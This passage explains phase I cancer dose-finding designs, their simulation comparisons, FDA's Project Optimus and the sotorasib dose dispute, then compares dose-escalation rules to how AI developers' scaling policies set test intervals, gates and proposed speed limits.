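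BOIN combines results from different doses only at the end, when the statistician estimates the MTD by isotonic regression. This method assumes that risk never falls as the dose rises, and averages neighbouring doses whose observed rates are in the wrong order. Suppose the invented trial ends with DLTs in two of nine patients at 33 mg, one of six at 50 mg and two of three at 70 mg. The observed rate at 33 mg, 22 percent, is closest to the target, but the rate at 50 mg is lower, at 17 percent. The method therefore pools the two doses and gives both an estimate of three in 15, or 20 percent. BOIN picks the highest dose when doses tie below the target, so the trial correctly recommends 50 mg.

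Isotonic regression uses only the order of the doses, not the distances between them. *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* proposes fitting a dose-response model at this stage instead. That would recover some of the lost information without changing the table that doctors use during the trial, but the recommendation would again depend on an assumed curve.

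### How the FDA treats these designs

BOIN's developers applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in March 2020 for a finding that the design was "fit for purpose", a public statement that drug developers can use a tool in a defined setting. The reviewers found errors in the published derivation and sent three rounds of questions. One correction was that the dose should go down only if the observed rate is above the upper boundary, not equal to it. The correction makes no difference for the usual targets, because no real count of patients gives a rate exactly equal to a boundary such as 0.3585. *BOIN Designs for Dose Escalation With Selected Dose Combinations* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected rule.

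In its December 2021 *Determination Letter*, FDA approves the corrected design for finding the MTD, but only the version that gives the three rates equal probability beforehand. FDA doesn't rank BOIN above other designs, and notes that others may also have done well in the simulations the developers submitted. It also warns that BOIN may be inaccurate when side effects appear late or patients take two drugs together.

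When a trial combines two drugs, the table can indicate a higher dose without showing which drug to increase. Chen and colleagues at the drug company Daiichi Sankyo describe an extension that chooses the neighbouring combination most likely to have a DLT rate between the two boundaries. They adapt it for trials that test only some of the possible combinations.

FDA's January 2026 draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, deals mainly with trials meant to show that a drug is safe and effective. Its short passage on dose finding in cancer lists BOIN, mTPI and mTPI-2 as model-assisted designs, also lists the CRM and the Bayesian logistic regression model, and mentions the 2021 finding in a footnote. It does not recommend one design over another. Most of its detailed advice, such as fixing prior distributions in advance and simulating a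 wide range of scenarios, concerns the later trials, but a precomputed table makes that advice easy to follow in phase I as well.

Commenting on the FDA's draft, Ji advises teams using BOIN to simulate how often small cohorts would send a trial back and forth between doses, and notes that many protocols already include a rule to limit this. Ji helped develop the competing mTPI and i3+3 designs, but the jump from 33 to 50 mg shows that the concern is real. The draft also questions the goal that all these tables share, which is to find the highest dose patients can tolerate. It suggests that looking for an optimised dose may be better for targeted drugs such as kinase inhibitors and antibodies.

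## Testing the designs against each other by simulation

A real trial can't show whether its design worked, because nobody learns the drug's true maximum tolerated dose (MTD). Statisticians therefore test designs on made-up drugs whose dose-toxicity curves they have chosen. A computer runs each design on the same curve thousands of times and counts how often the design recommends the right dose.

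### How a simulated trial works

To simulate a patient on 33 mg of the invented drug, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.20, the true risk at that dose, the patient has a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). After each cohort, the program applies the design's rule to either choose the next dose or end the trial with a recommended dose.

Luck affects the results unless the number of simulated trials is very large. If two equally good designs each find the MTD half the time, their scores could easily differ by 4 percentage points over 1,000 trials. With 10,000 trials, the difference would seldom be more than 1.5 points.

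### What to look for in the results

Most studies report correct selection, the share of trials that recommend the true MTD. This measure treats every wrong dose as equally bad. In one scenario simulated by Iasonos and colleagues, the target risk was 25 percent, the seventh dose had a risk of 24 percent, and the eighth had a risk of 28 percent. Three versions of the continual reassessment method (CRM) chose the seventh dose in only 17 to 23 percent of 20-patient trials. They mostly favoured the eighth, a mistake that would make little difference to patients.

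Designs that find the MTD equally often can also err in opposite directions. On one curve in the study by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the Bayesian optimal interval design (BOIN) and escalation with overdose control (EWOC) both found the MTD in 40 percent of trials, but BOIN recommended too high a dose in 22 percent and EWOC in 51 percent. *A model-assisted design for phase I oncology drug combination trials incorporating backfill* (2026) therefore reports correct selection, the share of trials that recommend an overdose, and an accuracy index that takes all the recommended doses into account.

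The usual measure of safety during the trial is the average share of patients treated above the MTD. For the invented drug, a simple 3+3 trial treats 15 patients on average, about 11 percent of them above the MTD. But 69 percent of trials treat nobody above the MTD, and the rest treat about five patients each above it. The average doesn't show how often a trial overdoses many people, which an ethics committee would want to know.

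Oron and Hoff complained in 2012 that simulation studies reported almost only averages. The study by Iasonos and colleagues was perhaps the only one they knew of that showed how much the number of patients treated at the MTD varied from trial to trial. In its first scenario, the CRM treated an average of 44 percent of patients at the MTD, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The 3+3 rule averaged 18 percent, with a standard deviation of 14. Despite the CRM's much higher average, some CRM trials still treated very few patients at the MTD.

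A design that needs fewer patients may still take longer. Iasonos and colleagues assumed 21 days of observation and found that the CRM took about five months longer than the 3+3 rule when two or three patients arrived each month and the CRM treated them one at a time. With slower recruitment the gap narrowed, and in some scenarios with eight doses the 3+3 rule took longer. Letting the CRM treat a new patient while waiting for one earlier result removed most of the delay without reducing accuracy.

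### Speed, accuracy and overshoot

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compared eleven designs on three dose-toxicity curves. The third dose was always the MTD, with a DLT risk of 20 percent, and the designs had a target at or near 20 percent. The table shows results for the curve on which the second and fourth doses had risks of 6 and 42 percent.

| Design | Average patients | Found the MTD | Recommended too high a dose | Patients treated above the MTD |
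|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple accelerated titration | 8 | 36% | 48% | 47% |
| 3+3 rule | 17 | 51% | 13% | 21% |
| 5+5 rule | 28 | 58% | 9% | 20% |
| BOIN | up to 24 | 59% | 13% | 13% |
| mTPI | up to 24 | 63% | 14% | 18% |
| EWOC | up to 24 | 57% | 33% | 30% |
| CRM | up to 24 | 74% | 8% | 15% |

Accelerated titration was by far the fastest and the least safe. This version treats one patient at each dose until someone has a DLT. It is a poor test of Simon and colleagues' designs because it leaves out the moderate side effects that they used as a warning.

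Part of the 3+3 rule's disadvantage comes from its small trials. The 5+5 rule works in much the same way but uses cohorts of five. With 28 patients, it was about as accurate as BOIN and EWOC. The CRM was clearly better than both rules on this curve, even though it treated fewer patients than the 5+5 rule.

The shape of the dose-toxicity curve mattered as much as the design. When the risk rose from 4 percent just below the MTD to 71 percent just above it, the CRM found the MTD in 76 percent of trials and the 3+3 rule in 64 percent. When the risks just below and above the MTD were 9 and 34 percent, those success rates fell to 54 and 40 percent. A design's success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the true risks used in the simulation.

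The team also added three very low doses to the start of the trial. With the 3+3 rule, the median number of patients rose from 12 to 21 and the share treated below the MTD rose from 50 to 71 percent. With the CRM, that share rose from 44 to 61 percent. Accuracy hardly changed for either design, because the extra doses were almost harmless and seldom caused a trial to stop early.

### When studies disagree

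In these simulations EWOC overshot more often than any design except accelerated titration, yet Zhou and colleagues found it too conservative. Both results could be right, because "EWOC" covers designs that may behave quite differently. The program that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used lets investigators raise the accepted chance of an overdose as the trial proceeds, and investigators can also round doses up or down and choose the final dose in different ways.

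The table designs also rank differently across the studies. mTPI beat BOIN by 4 or 5 points on all three of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' curves, but Zhou and colleagues found that BOIN and the keyboard design did better than mTPI, and that BOIN did about as well as the CRM. mTPI's flaw is that it stays too long at a toxic dose, so its score for correct selection may matter less than the decisions that reviewers objected to.

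Zhou and colleagues also found that letting the CRM skip doses greatly increased the chance of overdosing patients and gave little extra accuracy. Iasonos and colleagues had seen almost no difference between allowing skips and forbidding them.

### Where the 3+3 rule does well

Iasonos and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials in each of eight scenarios, with five or eight doses and a target toxicity rate of 25 percent. In the five scenarios where the highest dose was the MTD, the 3+3 rule identified it in 31 percent of trials on average, compared with 61 percent for the CRM. Under the 3+3 rule, 13 percent of patients received the MTD, compared with 46 percent under the CRM.

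The size of the trials doesn't explain this gap. With five doses, the median 3+3 trial had 18 patients and the CRM trials had 20. With eight doses, the 3+3 rule needed 27 patients and the CRM needed 20, yet the 3+3 rule found the MTD only about half as often. But these scenarios favour designs that escalate quickly, since a trial can't overshoot when the highest dose is the MTD.

The 3+3 rule did much better when the MTD was the second of eight doses. It found the MTD in 41 percent of trials, compared with 48 percent for the CRM, but the median 3+3 trial had 12 patients and three DLTs, while the median CRM trial had 20 and six. The two designs treated almost the same share of patients at the MTD. The CRM's skeleton was also badly wrong here. It placed the MTD at the fourth dose, where the true risk was 50 percent, and the basic CRM started there. Versions that started at the lowest dose also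 had a median of six DLTs.

The CRM also loses its advantage when there are few doses. Hinsley (2019), in *The continual reassessment method for phase I clinical trial design*, simulated trials with three doses and at most 18 patients. Across six scenarios, the 3+3 rule found the MTD in an average of 46 percent of trials. The CRM averaged between 36 and 49 percent, depending on the prior and the cohort size. Its results also varied more between scenarios, from 10 to 92 percent, compared with 30 to 63 percent for the 3+3 rule. With so few doses and patients, the CRM's accuracy depended heavily on whether the prior was close to the truth.

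None of these trials measures the risk at the MTD precisely. Iasonos and colleagues also let the CRM continue until a 90 percent interval for that risk lay between 10 and 35 percent. With five doses and a limit of 30 patients, only 22 to 34 percent of trials met that criterion. Berry's *Phase 1 Oncology Trials* (2026) gives an interval of 10 to 56 percent for the risk at the dose that BOIN chose in Yuan and colleagues' example, where five of 17 patients had a DLT.

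### Extra patients at the chosen dose

Investigators often treat more patients at the recommended dose after escalation ends, so comparing only the escalation phases can be unfair to the 3+3 rule. In *A statistical evaluation of dose expansion cohorts in phase I clinical trials* (2015), Boonstra and colleagues simulated the 3+3 rule and the CRM, each followed by an expansion cohort of 10 to 20 patients. Re-estimating the MTD with the new data made both designs more accurate.

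But a larger CRM trial with the same total number of patients and no separate expansion cohort did better still. This is probably because the CRM can move the extra patients to a different dose when the first choice looks wrong, whereas everyone in an expansion cohort gets the same dose. The larger CRM trial also treated 10 or 15 patients at the MTD, so investigators would still learn a good deal about that dose.

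Such a trial can't always replace an expansion cohort. *Expansion cohorts in phase 1 oncology trials*, a review published in January 2026, found that these cohorts had grown, often had several arms, and were increasingly used to test whether the drug works. To test this, investigators may need patients with a particular type of tumour, and may not want their doses to change.

### How well could any design do?

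Oron and Hoff describe a useful benchmark, an imaginary trial that shows whether each patient could tolerate each dose, although a real patient would take only one. On randomly generated curves, the CRM came very close to this benchmark on average.

Suppose the benchmark trial of the invented drug recommends the dose at which the share of patients with a DLT would be closest to 30 percent. It would find the MTD 46 percent of the time with 17 patients, 49 percent with 20, 57 percent with 30 and 85 percent with 100. A real design can beat these figures only if its starting assumptions happen to favour the right dose.

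The six-patient version of the 3+3 rule also uses about 17 patients on this drug and finds the MTD 22 percent of the time. That is less than half the success rate possible with the same number of patients, partly because the rule targets a risk below 30 percent. The benchmark also shows why statisticians report success rates near 50 percent for much better designs. Twenty or 30 patients often provide too little information to tell neighbouring doses apart.

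Random curves also make it harder for researchers to choose scenarios that suit their favourite design. When Oron and Hoff used them, the CRM and the up-and-down design were about equally accurate. Taken with the other studies, this suggests that replacing the 3+3 rule usually matters more than choosing among the better designs, provided the trial has more than a few doses.

### Designers testing their own designs

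People who run these comparisons have often invented one of the designs being tested. They choose the curves, the settings and the stopping rules, and may understand their own design better than the others. *Balancing the effective sample size in prior across different doses* (2025) tries to make its comparison fairer by adding early stopping rules to BOIN and the keyboard design, which normally lack them. But it uses four such rules for its own designs and only two of those four for BOIN and the keyboard design.

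The 2026 paper on drug combinations takes a better approach. Ten of its 16 toxicity scenarios come from the study that introduced the older design, and both designs follow the same rules for escalating, stopping and choosing the MTD. The paper's new design uses backfill, which means treating extra patients at lower doses that already look safe. According to the paper, adding backfill to BOIN in earlier work on single drugs made it more accurate in some scenarios and less accurate in others.

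*BE-BOIN*, from August 2026, tests its own design, which combines backfill with a method for handling side effects that appear late. The new design found the MTD in 55.4 percent of trials on average, compared with 56.1 percent for an existing version of BOIN with backfill and 52.0 percent for a CRM version. These differences are too small to matter much, but in the first scenario the new design took about a quarter less time than the existing BOIN version.

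The CRM version also overdosed 3.9 more patients per trial on average. It did best when the highest dose was the MTD, finding it in 87 percent of trials compared with 68 percent for the new design. The CRM could have been more accurate overall if the paper had included more scenarios like that one.

Simulated investigators also follow the protocol perfectly, which real ones don't. *Evaluation of deviation from planned cohort size* tested what happens when a team enlarges or shrinks a cohort in response to DLTs. The rate of correct selection changed by −3.7 to +1.3 percentage points for the CRM and by −4.5 to 0 points for BOIN. These changes are reassuringly small, but doctors depart from protocols in other ways too. Berry remarks that investigators can write 3+3 into a protocol and rely on a good safety committee to correct its mistakes, but a simulation of the rule alone omits those corrections.

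### The designs on the same nine patients

The invented trial so far has had no DLTs at 10 or 20 mg and one DLT among three patients at 33 mg. The table below shows each design's dose for the next three patients, then the dose that would follow each possible number of DLTs among them. The CRM and EWOC rows use the same one-parameter curve, and EWOC is set to allow a 25 percent chance of an overdose.

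| Design | Next dose | After 0 DLTs | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 rule | 33 mg | 50 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg |
| CRM | 50 mg | 70 mg | 50 mg | 33 mg | 33 mg |
| CRM, no increase after a cohort at or above the target | 33 mg | 50 mg | 33 mg | 33 mg | 20 mg |
| EWOC, overdose means a risk above 30% | 33 mg | 33 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg |
| EWOC, overdose means a risk above 35% | 33 mg | 50 mg | 33 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg |
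| BOIN | 33 mg | 50 mg | 33 mg | 20 mg | 20 mg |

Only the basic CRM goes straight to 50 mg, which happens to be the MTD. It is therefore also the only design that could reach 70 mg, where the risk is 45 percent, in the cohort after next. BOIN and the looser version of EWOC make the same choices. The two versions of EWOC differ after three of the four possible results, so a small change in the definition of an overdose matters more here than the choice between BOIN's table and EWOC's fitted curve.

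The 3+3 rule and BOIN differ only after exactly one DLT, which happens 38 percent of the time. This difference accounts for much of the 3+3 rule's tendency to recommend too low a dose.

### What real trials add

James and colleagues also applied the 3+3 rule to their data, which came from a real trial of the cancer drug AZD3514, and got the same MTD as with all six versions of the CRM. The 3+3 rule placed six patients at doses that were too low and six at doses that were too toxic. One trial can't settle which design is better, but this one shows that different designs can lead to the same dose.

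Other evidence comes from trials that used the newer designs. Iasonos and O'Quigley reviewed 53 CRM trials published between 2003 and 2013. According to Cytel's *Bayesian Trial Designs are Safe, Efficient & Flexible*, an average of 18 percent of patients had DLTs, and 74 percent received a dose at or near the MTD. The low DLT rate is good evidence against the fear that the CRM routinely harms large numbers of patients. The 74 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because the MTD in a real trial is the dose that the trial itself chose, so a trial that settled early on the wrong dose would also have a high percentage.

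Le Tourneau and colleagues found that trials using the 3+3 rule explored a median of six dose levels, compared with eight for accelerated titration and ten for modified versions of the CRM. This fits the simulations in which the CRM performs better with a long list of doses. But only about six of the 84 trials (7 percent) used the CRM, and their investigators may have chosen it because they expected to need many doses.

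## Weighing benefit as well as harm

The designs compared so far are meant to find the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and don't factor in whether the drug works. That makes sense if a higher dose always does more good. *Information borrowing in phase II randomized dose-ranging clinical trials in oncology* traces this assumption to chemotherapy and explains that many newer cancer drugs don't fit it. For these drugs, the MTD may not be the best dose.

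### When a higher dose adds little

A targeted drug acts on a particular molecule that the cancer depends on. Once it has blocked most copies of that molecule, a higher dose can't block many more, but it may still cause more side effects. In the simplest model of binding, a dose d blocks a share d/(d + K) of the target molecules, where K is the dose that blocks half of them. If K were 10 mg for the invented drug, raising the dose from 33 mg to 50 mg would increase the share of targets blocked from 77 to 83 percent, and the risk of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) from 20 to 30 percent. The benefit of immunotherapies, which help the immune system attack a cancer, can also level off as the dose rises.

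FDA's *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products* (2024) adds that months of even mild diarrhoea can make someone stop taking a drug that is working. The optimal dose has the best balance of benefit and harm, and is often below the MTD.

Companies have often brought drugs to market at the MTD. *Dose Optimization of Targeted Therapies for Oncologic Indications* examines five approved drugs, none of which had dose optimisation between the phase I escalation and approval. Four went on sale at the MTD or the highest dose tested. One of the four was niraparib, whose label later changed after a study tested 200 mg instead of 300 mg in some patients.

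### Sotorasib at 960 or 240 mg

Sotorasib treats lung cancers with a particular mutation in the KRAS gene. Its phase I trial planned daily doses of 180, 360, 720 and 960 mg, and none of the 129 patients had a DLT, according to *Dose Optimization in Oncology Drug Development*. Searching for the MTD therefore led to the top dose, and the drug's maker, Amgen, chose 960 mg. But *Improving the Dosing Schedules of Targeted Anticancer Agents* reports that patients had about as much drug in their blood on 180 mg as on 960 mg, because the body could absorb only a limited amount.

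FDA approved 960 mg in May 2021, after 36 percent of patients in a single-arm trial had responded. As FDA (2023) recounts, it also required Amgen to run a randomised comparison with a lower dose. Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues (2023), in *Sotorasib 960 mg versus 240 mg in pretreated KRAS G12C advanced NSCLC*, reported the results for 209 patients:

| Result | 960 mg | 240 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour responded | 32.7% | 24.8% |
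| Median time to progression or death | 5.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Median survival | 13.0 months | 11.7 months |
| Severe or worse side effects from the drug | 35.6% | 19.2% |
| Side effects interrupted treatment or reduced the dose | 39.4% | 22.1% |
| Side effects ended treatment | 12.5% | 9.6% |

The extra harm is clearer than the extra benefit. The higher dose, 960 mg, raised the rate of severe side effects by 16 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 28 points. The response rate was 8 points higher, with an interval from −4 to 20. The death rate was 25 percent lower, but the interval ran from 47 percent lower to 7 percent higher.

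Amgen argued in *LUMAKRAS® (sotorasib) Dose Comparison Study Results* that the response and survival figures favoured 960 mg, as did a colorectal cancer trial. Strohbehn, Lichter and Ratain replied in *Sotorasib, the Poster Child for Project Optimus* that the extra drug merely passes through the gut, causing side effects. They also noted that a lower dose would bring Amgen less money. Durbin (2024), a US senator, put the loss at 75 percent of the drug's revenue, since patients would need a quarter as many pills.

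The critics' best argument is about absorption, but they overstate it when they say the two doses produce identical blood levels. Hochmair, Vermaelen and colleagues, in *Sotorasib (960 mg or 240 mg) once daily*, found levels about 1.3 times higher on 960 mg. They also stated that the trial was too small for formal hypothesis tests. The trial therefore doesn't show that 960 mg prolongs life, or that 240 mg works just as well.

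In December 2023, Amgen (2023) announced that FDA considered the dose-comparison requirement fulfilled and that 960 mg would remain the approved dose. More than 15,000 people had received the drug by then. Strohbehn and colleagues suspected that FDA lacked the authority to change the dose without taking the drug off the market.

### What Project Optimus asks of companies

The FDA launched Project Optimus in 2021 to change how companies choose doses for cancer drugs. It issued draft guidance in January 2023 and a final version in August 2024. The main recommendation is that companies compare several dosages (both amount and schedule) before applying for approval, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them.

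Randomisation matters because patients who join a trial late, when doses are higher, may differ from those who joined early. The FDA also suggests hiding the dose from patients and doctors, who may expect more from a higher one. Companies should compare how many patients interrupt, reduce or stop treatment, and consider asking patients about their symptoms. The trial should be large enough to assess safety and activity at each dose, but it doesn't have to prove that one dose is better.

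The guidance is explicitly nonbinding, although Becker (2026), in *Regulatory challenges and current policy for cardiotoxicity detection in oncology drug development*, writes that the programme "mandates" randomised dose studies. Companies still have a strong reason to follow the guidance, because it warns that FDA may put a trial on hold if the company has not adequately justified the dose. The programme was still running in 2026, and Becker expected it to keep advancing.

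Dose-optimisation plans have become more common in industry protocols, but two accounts of the same study of 367 trials give different figures. Bhamidipati, who led the study, said in Targeted Oncology's *FDA's Project Optimus Drives Increased Dose Optimization in Early Trials* (2025) that the share with a plan rose from under 20 percent in 2021 to the "vast majority" in 2024. Subbiah, in *Impact of FDA Project Optimus Guidance on Design of Early-Phase Clinical Trials*, gives 30 percent. Both can be right if 30 percent is the average over the four years and most of the increase came late.

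### Cost and delay

Companies have a commercial reason to object to testing lower doses. *Dose Finding in Oncology* explains that such a test may seem a low priority when the higher dose is already good enough for approval. A company with a very promising drug may be even less willing to pay for the test, because approval already looks secure. Testing each extra dose also takes more patients, more time and sometimes a new tablet strength.

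The FDA answers concerns about delay by saying that companies can fit a dose comparison into a fast programme if they plan for it early. It does not accept expedited review, or difficulty in making several tablet strengths, as a reason to skip the comparison. It also argues that these trials are harder to complete once a drug is on sale, and that waiting until after approval may expose many people to a poor dose. The sotorasib case supports the point about exposure.

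The FDA keeps the cost down by not requiring proof that one dose is better, but small comparisons can mislead. Suppose the true response rates are 33 percent at the higher dose and 25 percent at the lower one. With 50 patients on each, the lower dose would look at least as good about a fifth of the time, and a company that then chose it would unknowingly give up a real benefit.

Cruz, Boixareu and colleagues (2026), in *Drug Development in Non-Oncogene-Addicted Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, describe a comparison of two doses of trastuzumab deruxtecan in 152 patients. The response rate was 49 percent on 5.4 mg per kilogram and 56 percent on 6.4. Drug-related lung disease, which can be fatal, affected 13 percent of patients on the lower dose and 28 percent on the higher one, a difference large enough for even a fairly small trial to reveal.

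### Two curves and a trade-off

Project Optimus mostly concerns comparisons made after escalation. Investigators can also weigh benefit during escalation by using a joint efficacy-toxicity design. The best-known example is EffTox, which Thall and Cook published in 2004 and the Matchpoint leukaemia trial later used.

EffTox fits one curve for DLTs and another for responses. The response curve has the form

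log odds of response = a + bx + cx²

where x is the logarithm of the dose on a convenient scale. The squared term lets the curve level off or even fall at high doses.

The clinicians set a minimum response rate and a maximum DLT rate, which were 45 and 40 percent in Matchpoint. For the invented drug, suppose they are 30 and 40 percent. After each cohort, a dose stays available if it has at least a small chance, often 10 percent, of a response rate above the minimum, and a similar chance of a DLT rate below the maximum.

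This test is lenient because early results provide little evidence. If every response rate seemed equally likely beforehand and none of three patients at 10 mg responded, the chance of a true rate above 30 percent would still be 24 percent (0.70⁴). That chance would fall below 10 percent only after six patients without a response. Results at other doses would change these figures somewhat.

To choose among the remaining doses, the design needs a trade-off contour, a line joining combinations of benefit and harm that the clinicians consider equally good. They usually describe three such combinations. Suppose they would be equally satisfied with a 30 percent response rate and no DLTs, a 40 percent response rate with 30 percent DLTs, or a response in every patient with 60 percent DLTs. A later version of EffTox draws a curve through these points and scores each dose by its distance from the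 curve:

score = 1 − {[(1 − E)/0.70]^p + (T/0.60)^p}^(1/p)

E is the response rate and T is the DLT rate. The numbers 0.70 and 0.60 come from the two extreme combinations, and setting p at 1.95 makes the contour pass through the middle one. Any dose on the contour scores zero, and a drug that always worked without causing a DLT would score 1.

The table adds invented response rates, which level off above 33 mg.

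| Dose (mg) | True DLT probability | True response probability | EffTox score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.22 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 33 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 50 (MTD) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| 70 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 93 | 0.60 | 0.55 | −0.20 |

The preferred dose is 33 mg, one level below the MTD. Going up to 50 mg would raise the response rate by 4 percentage points and the DLT risk by 10, which these clinicians consider too much added risk for the benefit. They would prefer 50 mg if its response rate were 58 percent. A trial would have to estimate both curves from a few dozen patients, so it could easily miss a difference this small.

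### Scores that fit in a table

A simpler method gives each patient's outcome a score from 0 to 100. Han, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Great Wall*, use 100 for a response without a DLT, 60 for a response with one, 40 for neither and 0 for a DLT without a response. The average score at a dose then reduces to

60 × response rate + 40 × (1 − DLT rate)

For the invented drug, this gives 57 at 20 mg, 62 at 33 mg and 60 at 50 mg, so 33 mg is again the best dose.

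Two designs based on BOIN use such scores. In U-BOIN, from 2019, investigators first escalate with BOIN's toxicity table and then use the average scores to choose doses for further patients. BOIN12, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the scores from the start. It ranks the current dose and the neighbouring doses by the chance that their true average score is above a benchmark. The statistician works out the rankings for every possible result in advance, so the team only has to look them up.

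The benchmark is halfway between 100 and the score of a dose that just meets both limits. That score is 42 for the invented drug, so the benchmark is 71. Suppose one of the three patients at 20 mg responded and two of the three at 33 mg did. If every average score was equally likely beforehand, the chance that a dose's average score exceeds the benchmark is 26 percent at 20 mg, 33 percent at 33 mg and 29 percent at the untried 50 mg. The next cohort stays at 33 mg because that dose has the highest chance.

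If only one patient at 33 mg had responded, that dose's chance would drop to 15 percent and the trial would go up to 50 mg. BOIN would stay at 33 mg in both cases, because its decision depends only on the DLT. In BOIN12, a poor response rate can therefore lead to a higher dose even after a patient has had a DLT, as long as the DLT rate isn't too high.

### An early measure of benefit

These designs depend on finding out soon after treatment whether the drug is helping, but a tumour may take longer to shrink than a side effect takes to appear. If the invented trial had to wait 12 weeks to judge every response, instead of four weeks to look for DLTs, it would reach 50 mg after 36 weeks instead of 12. *Evaluating Early‐Stage Oncology Clinical Trial Designs in the Era of Project Optimus* found 199 new designs that use both benefit and harm to choose a dose, but only 51 that deal with late evidence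 of benefit.

An early response may also be a poor guide to what patients care about most. Han and colleagues describe a trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, that compared melphalan alone with melphalan plus busulfan. The investigators stopped the trial early because only 14 percent of patients responded to the combination, compared with 41 percent on melphalan alone. In a later analysis, an estimated 90 percent of patients on the combination were alive after a year and their cancer had not progressed, compared with 77 percent on melphalan alone.

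The design by Han and colleagues uses early responses to narrow down the combinations of two drugs, then follows patients for longer before choosing one. In one simulated scenario, the combination with the best early score did not hold the cancer back longest. The new design found the right combination in 57 percent of trials, while a version that relied on early scores found it in 22 percent. However, Han and colleagues wrote the scenario themselves, and following patients for longer delays the choice of combination.

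### The exchange rate between benefit and harm

A toxicity-only design needs a target DLT rate, while a joint design also needs agreement on how much DLT risk a gain in response is worth. The choice of dose can depend on that judgement. With the scores of 60 and 40, one percentage point of response is worth 1.5 points of DLT risk. If the clinicians gave 80 to a response with a DLT and 20 to neither, one point of response would be worth four points of DLT risk. The best dose of the invented drug would then be 50 mg, which would score 57 on average, compared with 56 for 33 mg.

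The same change reverses the order of the sotorasib doses. If severe side effects replace DLTs, scores of 60 and 40 give an average of 47 for 240 mg and 45 for 960 mg, while scores of 80 and 20 give 36 and 39. The order of the trastuzumab deruxtecan doses also reverses if lung disease counts as the harm. So two people could accept all the trial results and still disagree about the dose. Agreeing on how to weigh benefit against harm would probably be even harder for AI, because its benefits and harms often fall on different people.

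Clinicians usually supply the scores, but the patients who live with the effects may score them differently. A patient who hopes to take a drug for years may weigh lasting diarrhoea more heavily than an oncologist would, while one with few months left may accept almost any side effect for a chance of a response. FDA recommends consulting patients and advocacy groups when choosing a dosage. In a joint design, this should happen before the first patient is treated, because people who have already seen the results can pick the scores that favour the dose they want.

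## How the size of AI scaling steps is set and proposed

A clinical protocol fixes the size of the step from 33 mg to 50 mg, makes the investigators wait four weeks before they take it, and forbids it if too many patients have had a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). Rules for AI usually impose only one of these three controls. A step-size rule limits how much larger the next model may be, a speed rule limits how far developers may advance in a given time, and a gate blocks the next advance until the developer has met a condition.

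### Testing at fixed multiples

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and at least every three months. Anthropic meant to set the warning level at the capabilities a model would have with about a sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. Because this sixfold margin was wider than the fourfold gap between tests, at least one test should have fallen inside it. If a model reached the warning level, Anthropic would pause training until stronger safeguards were ready.

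By 2025, the policy called for a full assessment when a model had a fourfold lead in effective compute over the last model assessed, judged by automated tests in risky areas. It also called for one when six months' worth of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and similar improvements had accumulated.

Other companies chose different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, or after a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

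These multiples set the timing of tests but did not limit the size of the step. Suppose a company planned a run with 100 times the effective compute of its last model. Anthropic's 2023 rule would call for tests at 4, 16 and 64 times the old level, while OpenAI's would call for six rounds of tests and Google DeepMind's for two. The company could go on to 100 times unless a test result was bad. OpenAI's framework, for example, barred further development of a model whose risk stayed "critical" despite safeguards.

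### A threshold based on acceleration

OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped the multiples when they revised their policies in 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 policy has no fixed multiple either. It relies on risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and argues that its safeguards are adequate. Of the clinical designs, this is closest to escalation with overdose control (EWOC), but it relies on a written argument instead of a limit on the calculated probability of an overdose.

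One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. Doubling a growth rate squares the growth factor over a given period, so the ninefold scaleup in Anthropic's example would become 81-fold (9 × 9).

The threshold uses the speed of progress as a warning sign but doesn't cap it. And because a company can measure its rate of progress only afterward, the 81-fold step may already be over by the time anyone is sure that the rate has doubled.

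### Limits on speed

In 2023, Cleo Nardo published an early proposal to cap the speed of scaling directly, in a post on the forum LessWrong called *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The target would let the compute used in training runs grow by a factor of 10^0.2 a year, which is an increase of 58 percent. At that rate, a fourfold increase would take three years.

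Raw compute is easier to check than effective compute, but a limit on it doesn't restrict gains from better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, effective compute would still grow almost fivefold a year (1.58 × 3), and a developer would reach a fourfold increase in about 11 months. This omission has probably become more important. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed.

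In August 2026, the AI Futures Project set out four options for US law. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. The group sees this as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile training data beforehand, and their staff could keep making models cheaper to run.

Another option is to reserve at least 70 percent of compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors got free. The AI Futures Project still assumes that the safety work would improve capabilities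 about as much as giving capability research another 5 percent of the compute. It suggests starting the safety share at 5 percent, so that companies would do little harm even if they misused all of it.

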